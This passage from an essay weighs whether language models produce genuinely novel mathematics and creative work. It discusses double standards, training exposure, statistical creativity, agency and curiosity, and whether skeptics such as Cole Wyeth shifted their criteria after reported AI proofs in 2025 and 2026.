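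Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf make a similar criticism about language models and distinguish two kinds of anthropocentric bias. The first is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested, when something else about the test may have caused the failure. GPT-6 Astra's apparent memory failures on ARC-AGI-3 are an example. The second is to assume that a model that passes must still lack the ability because it did not solve the problem as a person would. Someone who dismisses a proof only because the model's written reasoning looks strange makes the second mistake.

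The double-standard argument is correct about tests that most people fail. Suppose one mathematician in 1,000 ever introduces a concept that others adopt. If we learn that a particular mathematician never has, we learn almost nothing about her ability, because the same is true of 999 in 1,000. Likewise, one model's failure to introduce such a concept would be very weak evidence that it merely parrots.

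However, developers can run thousands of copies of a model on thousands of problems. If models had done as much work as 10,000 mathematical careers and were as inventive as the average mathematician, we would expect about ten new concepts, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 22,000. So as models do more work, it becomes harder to excuse a missing kind of novelty by saying that most people don't achieve it either. We would have to compare models with a whole profession rather than one mathematician. This also assumes that people ask models for concepts, but so far they have mostly asked for proofs.

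Emily Bender, a linguist and one of the paper's lead authors, objects to the comparison with people altogether. Bender (2024) writes that people now often ask how they can know that she isn't a stochastic parrot herself. She has decided not to talk with anyone who won't take her humanity as an axiom. In slides for a talk, Bender (2024) calls the argument dehumanizing because people who make it surely notice their own agency when they speak, but cast doubt on hers.

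This is a good answer to anyone who claims that people mean nothing by what they say, but it doesn't answer the narrower argument about tests. A defender of models can agree that Bender has intentions and that GPT-3 had none, and still point out that a test which counts recombination as parroting would also count much of Bender's writing as parroting. If the difference lies in intention, a test of recombination doesn't detect it.

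### Exposure

A more convincing reason to treat people and models differently is that models are trained on far more text than a person could read. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day over 80 years would read about 3.5 billion words. A corpus of ten trillion tokens contains roughly 7.5 trillion words, more than 2,000 times as many.

The difference in exposure can justify opposite conclusions about the same answer without any double standard. Suppose that a student and a model both solve an olympiad problem. Anyone who has seen the solution will reproduce it, and each of them has a 20% chance of solving the problem unaided. If the student had a 1% chance of having seen it, the probability that she solved it herself is about 95%:

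(0.99 × 0.2) ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 0.95

If the model had a 90% chance of having seen it, the same calculation gives about 2%:

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.02

The same rule gives different answers for a person and a model because the facts about them differ, so critics who discount a model's exam results are not necessarily being unfair.

But the discount shrinks as the answer gets harder to find, and if nobody has ever found the answer, the model cannot have seen it. Greater exposure still helps with such a problem, since the model knows more methods. Mathematicians working on the unit-distance problem could have read the papers on number fields, though, and hardly any thought to use them. The exposure argument is strong against problem 397, weaker against problem 1051 and very weak against the Riemann proof.

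### Creative compared with whom?

One way to avoid a double standard is to build the human comparison into the definition. *Can AI Be as Creative as Humans?* (Wang et al., 2024) asks whether AI can be as creative as a particular kind of person, rather than whether it can be creative. It calls a model relatively creative if an evaluator cannot distinguish its works from those of a hypothetical but realistic human creator who had the same influences in life. A more practical version, statistical creativity, measures the distance between the distribution of the model's responses to prompts and that of existing creators' responses.

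Total variation distance, a common measure of this kind, is easy to interpret. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If an evaluator sees one work, equally likely to come from the person or the model, the best possible success rate at guessing which is

(1 + δ) ÷ 2

where δ is the distance. At a distance of 0.1, even a perfect evaluator would be right only 55% of the time.

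The proposal is useful because people must name the human they are comparing the model with. A model might match an amateur poet but fall far short of Emily Dickinson, and the phrase "as creative as humans" doesn't distinguish between the two. Wang and colleagues also show in theory that a model can reach this standard if it properly fits data from creative people, which contradicts the view that fitting human data rules out human-level creativity.

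Testing novelty by whether an evaluator can tell a model's work from a person's has two problems. A program that memorized a poet's collected works and recited one at random would match her existing poems perfectly, so the evaluator would have to use prompts she had never answered. A model can also fail because it differs from a person in ways unrelated to creativity. An evaluator could easily tell a 17-million-line proof from a human one, but its length doesn't make it less new.

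### Intention, agency and curiosity

The remaining dispute is about what kind of thing can be creative. The philosophers Elliot Paul and Dustin Stokes have argued that something is creative only if an agent is responsible for making it. Whether a computer can be creative then depends on whether it can be an agent. Lindsay Brainard also requires curiosity, meaning a desire to find things out. She allows that current models may produce things that are new and valuable, but argues that they lack both agency and curiosity.

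*Exploring Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Creativity* (Sarkar, 2023) describes a similar view from the computer scientist Alan Blackwell. In his view, calling a model creative credits it with beliefs and goals it does not have, like crediting a calculator with a gift for arithmetic. When the output is good, he attributes the creativity to the person who makes use of it, as one would credit a tarot reader rather than the cards.

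Sarkar works through what this implies. A model that repeats a sentence is a plagiarist, one that repeats an idea in new words may be a plagiarist too, and neither is creative. A model that produces an idea nobody has had is not a plagiarist, but it still isn't creative, because it intended nothing. Evidence about novelty therefore makes no difference to the verdict on creativity.

People have good reasons to care about more than the output. Sarkar points out that two correct sorting programs always give the same result, yet computer scientists regard quicksort and mergesort as separate inventions because they sort in different ways. He also describes how, in October 2022, people who used AI to make manga-style art received death threats from a fan community that had long accepted drawings based on copyrighted characters. Since the fans evidently did not object to reuse itself, they may have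 cared about the effort and affection behind a drawing, or about how many pictures a machine can produce.

Critics make a mistake when they use an argument about agency to support a claim about novelty. If creativity requires intention and models have none, then models are not creative, but it doesn't follow that they only repeat their training data. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and conclude that a model was curious about a theorem because the theorem it produced is new.

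Curiosity is easier to investigate than intention, because we can look for behavior that usually goes with it. A curious mathematician chooses questions, drops the boring ones and keeps going when nobody has asked her to. None of the best-known results of 2026 tests this, since people chose the problems. If a model were given no task and produced questions that mathematicians wanted to answer, Brainard could still say that it wasn't motivated by a wish to know. But her claim would then rest on the model's inner experience rather than on something it had failed to do.

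### Have the goalposts moved?

Defenders of models complain that skeptics raise their standards whenever a model meets them. An exchange from February 2025 is a good test of this complaint, because one skeptic publicly stated what would count. Cole Wyeth had argued on the forum LessWrong that language models had "never done anything important". According to Wyeth, they had proved no theorem anyone cared about, written nothing people would want to read in ten years, and, despite all they had memorized, made no new connection in any science.

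Demski replied by asking for counterexamples. He passed on a rumor that a chemist stuck on one step of a synthesis got a fix from a language model, then couldn't find that fix anywhere online. Demski thought it plausible, though not certain, that models could produce insights absent from their training data. He mentioned an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris, though no training example had stated this. But people already knew where Paris was, so this was not a discovery.

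Wyeth predicted that nobody would find a convincing example. When asked what would count, he said the line wasn't sharp, but a proof of any open conjecture would be enough, as long as nobody had made up the conjecture for the purpose. His general standard was "conceptual knowledge production". Finding bugs in private software did not count, even though the software was not in the training data.

The examples people offered had familiar problems. Google's AI co-scientist produced five hypotheses, one of which matched a research team's unpublished finding, but the researchers had reportedly given the system one of their related papers. Google DeepMind's FunSearch found a record-sized "cap set" (a set of points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions. Someone objected that the language model was only one part of a larger search program, which had generated millions of candidates. In a mathematics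 paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez, language models suggested a conjecture and a more elegant proof, but the human authors had already proved the result.

One participant asked what disqualified the last example, since mathematicians also think of many half-baked ideas and reject most of them. The participant argued that if people give a model no credit for an insight until it can do the whole job alone, its progress will look like a sudden jump.

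Wyeth's criterion is clear enough to apply now. Problem 1051 met it on the most literal reading, since Erdős posed it long before language models existed. Wyeth might reasonably have answered that few people cared about it. He could not say that about the unit-distance conjecture, although the model disproved that one, and the Riemann hypothesis removes any doubt. The prediction that language models couldn't do novel research was wrong. The claim that they had not yet done anything important may well have been right in February 2025, and we can't check until 2035 whether people still want to read anything the models wrote.

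When a Claude model later scored higher than Wyeth had expected, he conceded a bet about AI progress rather than change his standard, and wrote that his earlier reasoning had not held up very well.

He had also raised the possibility of luck. If models suggest a huge number of ideas and we hear only about the ones that work, a single success means little. This objection was still reasonable in August 2026, when OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem but did not report how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. The number of failures matters for estimating how reliable a model is, but it matters less for whether a result is new, because failures on other problems don't make a correct proof any less new.

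Other skeptical statements were bad forecasts rather than changes of standard. Willison (2025) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who wrote in July 2025 that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon, though he added that some of the obstacles might soon be overcome. The proof arrived 16 months later. In February 2026, Scientific American reported that AI was nowhere near able to solve major open problems, and the unit-distance proof came out three months later.

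Skeptics can also respond to a success by giving more credit to people. Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who wrote that professional mathematicians had identified the unit-distance counterexample in a long transcript of the model's reasoning. OpenAI says that the model produced the mathematics and that people improved the exposition. This disagreement is about facts, and the full transcript would probably settle it. The mathematicians were checking the model's work if it had stated the counterexample and argued for it, but they supplied an important part of the discovery if they had to pick the idea out of many that the model treated alike.

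Sarkar suggests that standards shift even when everyone is sincere, because what people regard as creative in a job often depends on what a machine can do. Once software can write proofs, mathematicians may come to see posing questions and explaining answers as the creative part. Enthusiasts also change standards. Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "unsolved" problems, in effect comparing its answers with one website's records instead of with the literature.

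A standard introduced late in an argument can still be fair. Two tests are whether its supporters stated it before the result and whether they apply it to people. The demand that a proof be intelligible meets both tests fairly well, since mathematicians complained in 1976 that Appel and Haken's computer proof was not intelligible. The demand for a new concept meets the first test, because Barkeshli and colleagues published it before the unit-distance proof. It does less well on the second if critics use it to decide whether a model is original at all, since most mathematicians never introduce a new concept and are not called parrots for that.
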